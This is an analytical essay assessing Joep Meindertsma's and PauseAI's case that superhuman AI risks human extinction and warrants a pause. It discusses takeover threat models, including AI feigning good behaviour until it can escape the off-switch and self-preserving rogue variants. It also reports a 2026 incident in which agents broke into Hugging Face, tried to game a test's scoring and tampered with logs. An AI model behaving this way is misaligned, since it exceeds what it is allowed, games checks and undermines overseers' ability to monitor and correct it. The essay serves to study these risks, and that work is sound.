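# Joep Meindertsma's case that AI poses an existential risk and warrants a pause

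## Who Meindertsma is and what he argues

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur and the founder of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to stop companies from training ever more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) until somebody knows how to do it safely. He argues that AI more capable than people would probably escape human control, that this could end in human extinction, and that such AI may be close. He takes most of this argument from others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, and uses it to demand government action.

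### From an abstract interest to a campaign

Meindertsma works with databases by trade. He co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve citizens in decision-making, became chief executive of the software firm Ontola, and worked on Atomic Data, a specification for modelling and exchanging data. These details come from the biography accompanying Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?* (2024), a podcast interview with the host Spencer Greenberg. His background shows in his examples. When asked what AI might do wrong, he tends to start with computer security, particularly AI that finds flaws in software before the software's makers do.

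*The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), published by the news outlet Politico, reported that a talk by Bostrom first got Meindertsma preoccupied with the subject; other accounts credit Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He told Greenberg that for about seven years after that, he saw AI safety as an interesting abstraction, somebody else's problem that would not happen in his lifetime. After OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4, the language models behind the ChatGPT boom, he came to believe that it could happen in his lifetime and "pretty soon".

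By this account, Meindertsma turned a hobby into a campaign because he realised that the danger from AI might come soon enough to reach him and his family. He doesn't describe coming across a new argument that AI was dangerous. Timing is the easiest part of his case to check against events. In June 2023, *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023) quoted him as seeing "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months, but nobody did.

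The change was emotional as well. Around the launch of GPT-4 he cried every few days for about two months, and he compares the period to taking in the diagnosis of a dangerous disease. The experience seems to have shaped how he argues. When people shrug off the risk, or say that it won't matter because everyone will be dead, he tends to attribute their reaction to denial or "some sort of coping mechanism" as well as answer it. He may be right about some of them, but a view held for comfort can still be correct, so his case has to hold up without that explanation.

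Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Others now run it day to day. Its *About Us* page lists Maxime Fournes as chief executive and Meindertsma as board chair. Its *Legal Information*, which includes the foundation's 2026 policy plan, also lists him as chairman and board members as unpaid.

### Where he makes the case

The fullest signed statement of the argument is an article that Otto Barten and Meindertsma published in TIME magazine in 2023. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to human survival, and is now the secretary of PauseAI's board. The article includes every step of the argument, but nothing in it shows who wrote which parts. Meindertsma makes some of the same points himself on the podcast, which helps a little with attribution. In both places he contrasts the seven months that OpenAI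 spent testing and adjusting GPT-4 with Google's hurried release of a rival, and blames competition between companies.

The podcast is the better source for how Meindertsma reasons when challenged, because Greenberg raises a series of objections and Meindertsma concedes several. Clearer Thinking released the episode in April 2024, but the conversation probably took place some months earlier, since Meindertsma says the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause is about nine months old.

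His latest substantial statement is Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from July 2025. The newsletter's writer calls PauseAI's website the best in the world at explaining AI risk to laymen, and the questions are mostly gentle. Meindertsma makes the same argument as in 2023, moving from human-level AI to something far beyond it, then to the loss of human control and the need for a global halt.

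The 2023 news reports add short quotations and firm dates. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a forum post by Miller, Elmore and joepio (2023), presents the subject as a list of questions, including whether the risk on the present course is acceptable and how hard the technical problem is. Joepio is Meindertsma's user name. The post also advertises a protest, and its three writers say they aimed for an unbiased view but may not have achieved it.

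Most of what Meindertsma has said on the record therefore dates from 2023 and 2024, before the AI systems of 2026. In 2026, his colleagues da Rui and Fournes wrote PauseAI's own recent account of its strategy, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, with help from a co-leader of the German chapter.

PauseAI's website goes into more detail than Meindertsma does anywhere under his own name, with separate pages on topics such as why an AI takeover could be very likely and how to rebut sceptics. The pages are unsigned, and contributors have edited them over the years. Meindertsma evidently started the site, since the instructions for programmers still give his personal account as the place to copy its code from. But under the same instructions, anybody can write and propose an article, which the site publishes automatically once an authorised person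 accepts it.

One early PauseAI page sounds like Meindertsma. In its Dutch text for the first protest, in May 2023, PauseAI (2023) asked whether readers would board an aeroplane if half of its builders saw a 10% chance of a crash, and he put nearly the same question to Corporate Crime Reporter two years later. This is weak evidence that he wrote the page, because the comparison was circulating widely that spring. The pages are best attributed to PauseAI, which publishes them. As its chair, he would presumably object to anything he thought badly wrong, but someone else may have written any given sentence.

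### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. Meindertsma mostly uses the term to mean extinction. He grants that existing AI systems carry risks, but he told Greenberg that he cares most about future models because they could do much more harm.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Barten and Meindertsma call it "human-level AI". They first define it by a "broad range of cognitive tasks", but a few lines later they credit it with "almost all tasks". They reason that AI research is a task, so such an AI could improve AI. This conclusion follows only from the second wording, because a system could match people at many tasks and still be a poor researcher. In 2025 Meindertsma used a stricter definition, AI that can do all of humanity's intellectual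 work, including research and lobbying politicians. That definition does support the conclusion, but AI would presumably take longer to meet it.

If AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds the next, capability could grow very quickly in what is called an intelligence explosion. It would end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything. Barten and Meindertsma describe a "godlike" AI that would outsmart people as people outsmart insects. One reader, commenting on a copy of the article posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, called it a reasonable summary of the case for a pause but thought it relied a bit too heavily on the intelligence explosion hypothesis.

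Greenberg also raised the sceptics' objection that intelligence is not one quantity. GPT-4 already knew more than any human ever had but was less capable than most people in other ways, so he asked why anyone should talk about a machine that is simply smarter than everyone. Meindertsma agreed that intelligence has many dimensions and asked listeners to picture a circular chart with a spike for each ability. GPT-4 has one shape on this chart, with a long spike for knowledge and perhaps a shorter one for reasoning, and a person has a different shape. He said that one of the possible shapes belongs to an AI whose combined abilities are very dangerous, but admitted that he wasn't sure what that shape looks like.

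He calls the spikes in ability that matter "dangerous capabilities", meaning skills, such as finding software flaws or designing pathogens, that could do mass harm whatever else the AI can do. This improves on the article because even a reader who finds a godlike machine far-fetched can worry about an AI that might be hopeless at half of what people do and still be able to break into computers all over the world.

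The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI to have the goals people want it to have. A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI models at a given time. Meindertsma's proposed pause applies only to frontier models. It would halt the training of models above a set level until the responsible authorities judge further development safe, but existing models would stay in use. PauseAI's condition for resuming is that AI be provably safe, meaning that a mathematical proof guarantees it will not behave in specified catastrophic ways. Meindertsma told Greenberg that he does not know exactly how to define provably safe AI, let alone how to build it.

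### The argument in outline

Meindertsma nowhere numbers his steps. Put in order, they run like this:

1. AI far more capable than people would be able to overpower them.
2. Nobody can reliably give such an AI the right goals.
3. It may come soon.
4. A pause can be undone, and a catastrophe cannot.

Therefore governments should halt the training of frontier models now.

The argument needs both of the first two premises, because a superintelligence with the right goals would not be a threat, and a program with the wrong goals would be only a nuisance if people could switch it off. Together they imply that building superhuman AI with present knowledge would probably end badly. But they support a big research programme as much as a halt, and the third premise is what makes the matter urgent. Meindertsma accepts that one can pause too early, since AI is also valuable. He told Greenberg that the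 time to stop is when the risk becomes unacceptably high, and he thought that it already had. In May 2023 he had told Volpicelli that AI was advancing faster than alignment research, a worry that combines the second and third premises.

Premise 4 addresses doubt about the other premises. Greenberg suggested that AI developers would find the proposal maddening because it would stop their work with no indication of when they could resume. Meindertsma agreed that it was "a bit vague", but answered that society can resume development whenever it chooses, whereas the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be irreversible. Barten and Meindertsma also reach this conclusion by arguing that people are good at solving problems when they get many tries, and that a first uncontrolled superintelligence might not allow a second try.

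An argument of this form can hold despite great uncertainty, but only if the probability of catastrophe is more than negligible. Without that condition, it would forbid every technology for which someone has imagined a disaster. Meindertsma therefore has to say how likely he thinks the catastrophe is, and he gives an estimate.

His discussion of dangerous capabilities complicates the second premise. If a user wants to shut down a power grid and an AI does exactly what the user wants, the grid fails even though nothing has gone wrong with the AI's goals. He therefore gives two cases for a pause, one about machines that escape human control and one about machines that obey people who intend harm. Solving the alignment problem would answer only the first. His description of provable safety covers both, because it requires that an AI not go rogue and not help anyone make biological or cyber weapons.

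The conclusion also rests on two assumptions that the four premises leave out. The first is that no milder measure would be enough. Meindertsma said in the podcast that he would switch to a better strategy if he saw one, and da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". The second is that all companies would observe the pause. If careful companies stopped and reckless ones carried on, the pause would still be reversible but might leave everyone worse off. Meindertsma has recognised this problem from the start. He told Khatsenkova in June 2023 that nobody could "just ask nicely" for companies to stop, and that nations compete just as companies do, which is why he wanted an international summit to agree on the moratorium.

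## Why he expects superhuman AI to escape human control

Meindertsma thinks people could lose control of an AI even if nobody builds a malicious one. He argues that companies know how to make an AI capable but not how to determine what it will try to achieve, and that almost any goal would give a capable enough AI reasons to get people out of its way. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* gives the fullest version of this argument and follows much the same reasoning as the TIME article.

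### Goals that nobody can specify or check

Engineers build a large AI model by starting with a more or less random system and repeatedly adjusting it towards the behaviour they want, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They then look at what they have got. PauseAI defines intelligence as how good something is at achieving its goals, and argues that this process produces intelligence without determining what the goals are. Nobody knows which goals a system will pursue after training. PauseAI doesn't believe that chatbots are conscious, and its argument requires only that an AI "wants" things in the sense that a chess program wants to win.

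Barten and Meindertsma list several ways an AI could end up with a bad goal. A malicious person might supply it, a well-meaning person might not think it through, or something might corrupt it during training or use. The last possibility includes inner misalignment, in which a model does well on a limited set of training examples but then pursues the wrong goal in the real world. For example, a robot trained to tidy rooms where all the rubbish is red may have learned to remove rubbish or to remove red things. Its makers can't tell which until it comes across something red that isn't rubbish, such as a coat.

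One reader of a list of AI risk arguments by the research group AI Impacts found this worry more compelling when computers couldn't understand language. Today's models learn about human motives from human writing, so they have a fairly good idea of what people mean. That answers the old fear that a machine would take its orders too literally, but not Meindertsma's fear, because an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. PauseAI also counts a model's knowledge of people among the dangers.

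A better objection, also on the AI Impacts list, is that it is unclear whether AI would tend to have goals that are bad for people. Meindertsma needs something close to the claim that the goals would probably be bad, which is much stronger than the claim that nobody can guarantee good ones.

### From an odd goal to extinction

His argument relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same sub-goals. One of PauseAI's examples is an AI whose goal is to calculate pi. It would have a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it calculate more digits. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off or given a different goal, because either would stop it from calculating. The same reasons would apply to an AI whose goal was to find a cure for cancer. PauseAI therefore claims that it can predict something about a superintelligence's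 behavior without knowing its purpose.

In Barten and Meindertsma's view, a superintelligence could then wipe out humanity without being hostile. People have wiped out other species mostly by using their habitats for something else, and the two expect a superintelligence to treat people the same way as it pushes its goals "to their limits".

Those last words matter because an AI whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always make use of another computer, whereas an AI whose goal is to book a flight is finished once it has booked it. Neither the TIME article nor PauseAI's page explains why training would produce a system with an unlimited goal rather than something more like a conscientious employee. PauseAI says that a goal "even a little different" from the intended one could be disastrous, but this seems to follow only if the AI pursues that goal without limit.

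AI Impacts also objects that the argument appears to apply to corporations, which seek resources, resist being closed down and pursue aims that differ from the public's, yet haven't ended the world. One reader replied that governments keep corporations in check, and that an organisation using vast amounts of AI to find loopholes would be harder to govern. That seems right, but it means that convergent sub-goals are catastrophic only in something that nobody can restrain.

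AI Impacts questions the comparison with other species. It points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them, and that human dominance may owe more to shared culture than to individual brains. This objection is weaker than it seems, because AI models learn from the written part of that culture and can pass information between copies far faster than people can talk. AI Impacts also observes that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without exterminating them, and that most colonies eventually became independent. This is a better objection, because one side can be far stronger and still have uses for the other. Barten and Meindertsma imagine a superintelligence paying people to do things for it, and it would need those people alive for as long as it depended on their work.

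### The off-switch and the selection argument

PauseAI accepts that people could presumably switch off a dangerous AI if it were short of superintelligence. A superintelligence, however, would know about the switch and could predict what would make people use it, so it might behave well until it was certain that it could get rid of them. Its good behaviour would then be very weak evidence that it was safe, since a dangerous AI biding its time would behave the same way as a trustworthy one.

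This argument is hard to test, because no amount of good behaviour counts against it. But an AI presumably becomes able to deceive people some of the time before it can deceive them every time, so earlier systems should make mistakes that people notice. PauseAI cites existing cases of AI systems deceiving people, which are the sort of mistakes one would expect at this stage. How much warning they give depends on how long the stage lasts, and an intelligence explosion could make it very short.

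PauseAI also argues that an AI could start trying to preserve itself without reasoning about its goals. People copy useful AI models, alter them and discard the rest, a process that resembles natural selection but is faster and more deliberate. With so many variants and prompts, one model will sooner or later try to preserve itself. Because "a single rogue AI is all it takes", PauseAI concludes that this model will take over even if almost every other one behaves perfectly.

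The first half of this argument is sound arithmetic. If each variant has one chance in a thousand of trying to preserve itself, and people try 5,000 independent variants, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. But if each variant that tries has a one-in-a-million chance of beating everybody who wants to stop it, the chance of a takeover from all 5,000 is only about one in 200,000. These numbers are invented, and the chance of success would rise as models became more capable, perhaps steeply. Still, we can't infer much about the risk of a takeover from the number of attempts without an estimate of how likely each attempt is to work.

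An AI can have a destructive goal without being able to achieve it, as PauseAI's own example shows. Somebody built ChaosGPT, an agent (an AI that carries out tasks on its own) running on GPT-4, and instructed it to destroy humanity. It searched the internet for the most destructive weapon, found the Tsar Bomba, a 50-megaton nuclear bomb, and tweeted about it. PauseAI explains that it got no further because "it wasn't that smart". A rogue variant would also have to get past all the well-behaved AIs that people could use against it. Developers would presumably discard a model that openly resisted shutdown, which makes open resistance rarer but does nothing about resistance they fail to notice.

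### Whether the AI would win

Barten and Meindertsma use a chess analogy to argue that a superintelligence would beat people in a conflict. Someone playing the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can predict that they will lose without knowing which moves he will make. Similarly, Barten and Meindertsma don't claim to know how a superintelligence would achieve its goals, but they suggest it might hack much of the internet, flood social media with a convincing false reality, or hire people with money it had earned or stolen.

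A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article called this a bad analogy because the more intelligent side can lose if the other side starts from a better position. The commenter said they could easily beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, if it played without its queen, and would lose a cage match against an angry bear despite having a PhD. They added that people know Carlsen will win because they have seen him play, but nobody has seen a war between humans and AI.

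People who replied to the comment pointed to an AI's knowledge, which is a kind of resource, and to its speed, which would leave people "like plants or rocks" beside it. PauseAI makes the same point about speed by comparing neurons, which fire about 100 times a second, with transistors, which can switch a billion times a second, though this compares components rather than minds. PauseAI also observes that software can run in many places at once and add hardware to itself, which is harder to dismiss.

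The commenter has the stronger argument about the chess analogy. Chess players start with equal forces, but in a conflict with AI, people would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the off-switch. AI Impacts argues more generally that there are many forms of power, and that competence may not eventually outweigh all the others. PauseAI's definition of intelligence as success at achieving goals hides this problem, because it makes the more intelligent side win by definition. The open question is then whether an AI that excels at mathematics or programming is intelligent in that sense.

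But an AI doesn't have to start the game a queen down. The off-switch argument matters most here, because an AI could behave well and wait while people gave it computers, money and responsibility. This makes Meindertsma's case against the commenter stronger than the chess comparison suggests, but it also requires the AI to hide its intentions for as long as it waits.

Someone replied by asking what would count as proof, short of a global catastrophe. Smaller contests would provide some evidence, such as ones in which AI agents try to break out of a computer system while competent people try to contain them.

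### Danger without superintelligence

Meindertsma avoids much of this dispute by arguing that an AI can have dangerous capabilities without being a superintelligence. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he named manipulating people and very good reasoning as examples besides hacking. He considers such reasoning dangerous because it could lead to inventions that nobody can predict.

His example is the zero-day, a software flaw that its makers don't yet know about. Criminals and governments buy working methods of exploiting these flaws. Meindertsma put the price at around $100,000 each, and said that Stuxnet, the virus that targeted Iranian nuclear facilities, used seven. Seven would cost $700,000 at that price, which keeps such attacks mostly in the hands of governments. He then supposed that a new AI cuts the cost to a few cents and that anyone can use it. Most users would try to repair software,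 but a few would try to cause havoc, and they would have the advantage during the couple of weeks that defenders need on average to patch their systems. PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models* adds that an attacker has to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all.

A good part of this has already happened. Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, reported that AI models were finding zero-days for "a few dollars" each. Meindertsma's $100,000 is the price of a finished exploit, so the price has fallen less than the two figures suggest. Song also gave a much longer patching time for some defenders, with hospitals averaging 471 days. By April 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) was warning that AI could reportedly cut the work of finding and exploiting a flaw from months to hours. In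 the same month Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it judged the model too risky, though it was not a superintelligence. According to the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* (2026), the company said Mythos had found unknown flaws and written working exploits with minimal human input.

The closest thing to a full test came in October 2026, with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first of the two critical flaws in August 2026 with help from an OpenAI model, during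 an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, also with AI.

PauseAI's cybersecurity page lists three conditions for a disaster of this kind: an AI can find zero-days, bad actors get hold of it, and they strike before defenders have patched. The first condition held in part. Calif said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, and Wiz, in a post quoted in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), described the attack as "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". The second condition also held, because Calif used only generally available models. The third mostly did not, because the finders told PHP's maintainers, who quietly got fixes to the largest web hosts over the following weeks before publishing them on 21 October.

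By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes more than 50,000 attempts against one laboratory's monitoring systems, and 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. As late as December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

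The mechanism Meindertsma described was real, but the disaster he expected from it didn't follow, at least in those first days. If anything, he underestimated how long patching takes. But he left out that defenders who find a flaw first can keep it secret while they repair it. Relying too heavily on that secrecy would be rash. Whittaker thinks "we got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit, and notes Amazon's finding that some attackers were using them before the fix became public.

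The case also raises a problem for PauseAI's preferred remedy, a ban on training any model that can find zero-days. Such a ban would have denied the tool to attackers, but it would also have left two serious vulnerabilities in most of the web for somebody else to discover. PauseAI accepts that AI could "dramatically improve cybersecurity everywhere" if companies used it to repair software before releasing it.

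Meindertsma's case for regulation is easier to accept if it rests on dangerous capabilities rather than superintelligence, but those capabilities alone don't establish an existential risk. A wave of hacked websites or a failed power grid would not amount to extinction. AI Impacts accepts that AI could speed up the development of far worse technologies, but doubts that any capable of causing extinction will be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

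### Why solving alignment would not be enough

Even if researchers learned how to give an AI exactly the goals they intended, Barten and Meindertsma would ask whose goals those were. What OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants from a superintelligence may be very different from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants. Democracy is the best method people have found for combining such wishes, but Barten and Meindertsma doubt that any existing political system could control such a powerful machine. Even agreement might not be enough, because people are bad at foreseeing the side effects of what they want, just as the inventors of the steam engine did not foresee climate change.

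PauseAI puts more weight on the power an obedient superintelligence would give whoever controlled it. They could build new weapons, hack every computer and overthrow governments, and the result might be a utopia or an "Orwellian nightmare". PauseAI therefore asks for democratic control of superhuman AI as well as proof that it is safe. Meindertsma told Greenberg that before anyone resumes development, people should agree on who gets to own such an AI and "turn their wishes into reality". He was sympathetic to a proposal to put all frontier development into one organisation. He conceded that this would centralise an enormous amount of power, but would rather see that power under democratic control than in the hands of OpenAI or DeepMind.

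Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, would solve the problem by giving everybody a superintelligence. Meindertsma thinks this world would be extremely unstable. One owner might use theirs to seize land or disable the others, and Meindertsma expects that only one would remain after a chaotic period. Greenberg agreed, unless people had first learned to constrain the machines very well.

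This depends on attack being easier than defence, as does the zero-day example. If a small lead lets one AI disable all the others, the world does collapse into a monopoly. If defenders with similar AI can usually hold out, the result might look more like today's world of unequal countries, few of which are conquered in any given year. The PHP case is modest evidence that defenders can hold out, though the defenders there had a head start.

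AI Impacts objects that the argument about values would apply to anything that gives people more power, and that human values might turn out to be fairly similar after enough reflection. The concentration of power is harder to dismiss, since few technologies could give one company so much power. But people could still be alive under a permanent dictatorship, so it would count as an existential catastrophe only if humanity could never recover from it, and Meindertsma doesn't really argue that it couldn't.

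### The alignment premise in 2026

Meindertsma's early case relied largely on thought experiments and odd laboratory results, but he now has a much better example. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated together with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. They seem mostly to have been seeking information about how the test awarded points. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the same title that the agents also worked on tricking the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs.

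This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents pursued a harmless goal, doing well in a test, by breaking into other people's computers and interfering with the means of monitoring their own behaviour. The incident also supports Meindertsma's point to Greenberg in the podcast that things can go wrong inside a laboratory before a company releases anything. However, the agents apparently were not mainly trying to survive, and they left enough evidence for outsiders to study their reasoning afterwards. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, another of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and fears that it might be the last. That fear makes sense if later systems get better at hiding evidence of what they did.

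Anthropic also treats misalignment as a possible source of catastrophe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company's risk report of August 2026 considers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, risks from automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. The first and third roughly match Meindertsma's two fears, that machines will escape control and that they will help people do harm. The match supports his choice of worries more than his estimate of how serious they are, because a company can study a danger and find it small.

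Meindertsma claimed that nothing dependable would stop a much more capable model from taking over. He did not claim that existing models would do so, and a break-in at one company is far from a takeover. To the extent that people are safe because models have limited abilities, they become less safe as those abilities grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR study of the skills that models need for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that these skills were also getting harder to measure. It may therefore be difficult to tell when models' limits no longer protect people.

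The best evidence against his view comes from alignment research, which has found ways to make models behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

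Such methods would have to become dependable before the models became dangerous. PauseAI similarly objects to OpenAI's plan to have future AI systems solve alignment, because nobody can guarantee that an AI able to do this will arrive before one that is catastrophically dangerous. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but not a reason to expect it to fail, which Meindertsma needs to support the claim that superhuman AI would probably escape.

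## Why he thinks dangerous AI could arrive soon

The faster AI improves, the less time researchers have to make alignment methods dependable. Meindertsma thinks dangerous AI could arrive soon, though he doesn't claim to know when. The fullest version of his reasoning is PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*. The page is unsigned and seems to date from 2024, since it describes Claude 3 as Anthropic's latest model.

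### Gains that multiply

An AI model needs chips, data and algorithms, and PauseAI observes that all three are improving at once. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on 10,000 specialised chips, while Meta had announced that it would have 600,000 newer ones, each about ten times as fast. GPT-4 learned from roughly 20 times as much text as GPT-3. Software built around a model can also improve its results without new training, by letting it look things up or work in many small steps.

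These gains multiply, since a better algorithm makes better use of every chip. Suppose that each year a company buys 40% more chips, its chips get 30% faster, and better algorithms get 50% more out of the same computation. Its effective computing power then grows by a factor of 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2.7, every year. After five years it has about 150 times as much as it started with, compared with less than eight times from the better algorithms alone.

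PauseAI concludes that AI capabilities grow exponentially, but its multiplication shows this only for the inputs. If each tenfold increase in computing power brought the same improvement, 150 times as much would bring only a little over two such improvements. Even one could matter a great deal, though, if it turned a mediocre hacker into an excellent one. Some of PauseAI's figures also measure different things. A design that runs a model five times as fast makes it cheaper to use but not necessarily more capable, and Meta intended its 600,000 chips for several models rather than one.

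PauseAI thought that scaling up might produce dangerous capabilities "in a year or two", or sooner given the other gains. That was a good guess for hacking, since about two years later, in April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview as too risky to release.

### What the forecasts show

PauseAI also argues that forecasters keep underestimating how fast AI will advance. In 2022, AI researchers expected that AI would take 17 years to write a New York Times bestseller, but in 2023 a professor in China won a literary competition with a book that AI had written. This example is weak because winning a contest is much easier than writing a bestseller.

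The better-known example comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. PauseAI reports that the community's forecast for "weak AGI" moved from 2057 to 2026 in about three years, though elsewhere it gives the original forecast as 2055. Meindertsma told Greenberg that AI researchers' estimates had also dropped quickly since GPT-3 and GPT-4.

What counts as weak AGI here is quite specific. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for a single system:

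- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

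The question's text, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduced, also excludes four separate programs joined together. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game.

PauseAI counted two of the four tests as passed, because GPT-4 had scored 94.4% on Winograd schemas and 89% on SAT maths. It attributed GPT-4's failure to pass a Turing test to OpenAI training it not to mislead people, and thought GPT-4 might get through Montezuma's Revenge with a clever set-up. It therefore concluded, "We already have (weak) AGI."

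That doesn't follow, because the question requires one system to pass all four tests. Only two have been passed, though the other two seem within reach. Even passing all four would not show that an AI could do most intellectual work, let alone escape human control.

The forecast has since slipped. In late October 2025 the community's date was 17 October 2027, and a 2026 listing on Metaculus gave 3 September 2027 and still showed the question as unresolved. AI advanced in the meantime. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions. The question may have stayed unresolved because nobody had put one system through all four tests.

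On Metaculus's harder question, about the first fully "general" AI, the forecast moved from June 2033 to November 2030 between the same two snapshots. So Meindertsma can still say that estimates are falling, and on a question that matters more. That doesn't mean they will keep falling, because forecasters who expected that would presumably have lowered their estimates already. Forecasters also expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, with a range from about 8 months to nearly 10 years.

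### The Ilya threshold

PauseAI considers the ability to do AI research more important than any other AI ability. It uses the term "Ilya threshold" for the point at which an AI does this research better than someone like Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Such an AI could start to improve itself, either because people told it to or because being smarter would help it achieve some other goal. PauseAI thought each round of improvement might take weeks, since training GPT-3 took 34 days. If the AI could improve the software around a model without retraining it, a round might take only minutes.

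Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly each round follows the last. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double its research ability. If each doubling halves the time to the next, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into two years. But if improvements become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, each doubling still takes 12 months and there is no intelligence explosion. A shortage of chips for experiments could have the same effect.

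AI can also speed up research well before it outdoes Sutskever. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor, but adds that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

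### The first warning sign: AI research

In 2024 PauseAI was somewhat reassured that AI could neither hack better than the best hackers nor do AI research as well as the best researchers. It expected "a new regime of increased risk" once AI could do either.

The best evidence on AI's ability to do AI research is very close to what PauseAI feared. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI always did the programming. 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did the tasks under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. At that rate, it would need about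 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is quite uncertain.

That is still not the Ilya threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, picking them for their quick feedback and easily checked results, whereas a top researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on. They also found that although efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, the models' final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. Models may reach the expert's result sooner and then find each further step harder, which could stop an intelligence explosion.

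Jaffe and Sherburn also put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's probability of an explosion driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that eight small tasks represent frontier research.

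Models look worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with experienced researchers' choices. Most models did little better than chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their judgements, while the models had no chance to do so. This objection is serious because the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. Each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs. The test gives some reason to doubt that models match experts at these judgements, but it can't show how far behind they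 are.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. The AI agents often arrived at the same problems as people, but much less often at the same concrete approaches. A mismatch is not always a mistake, though, because an AI with better judgement than people would also make different choices.

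These results are less comforting for Meindertsma than they first appear. AI agents have also done well at alignment research, but they were working on failures that researchers could measure. If AI mainly speeds up work with a clear score, it could make models more capable long before it can identify worthwhile safety research.

### The second warning sign: hacking

The most impressive hacking result in these months was a codebreaking attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes prove that a message comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, had found the attack, which halves HAWK's effective key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about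 $100,000.

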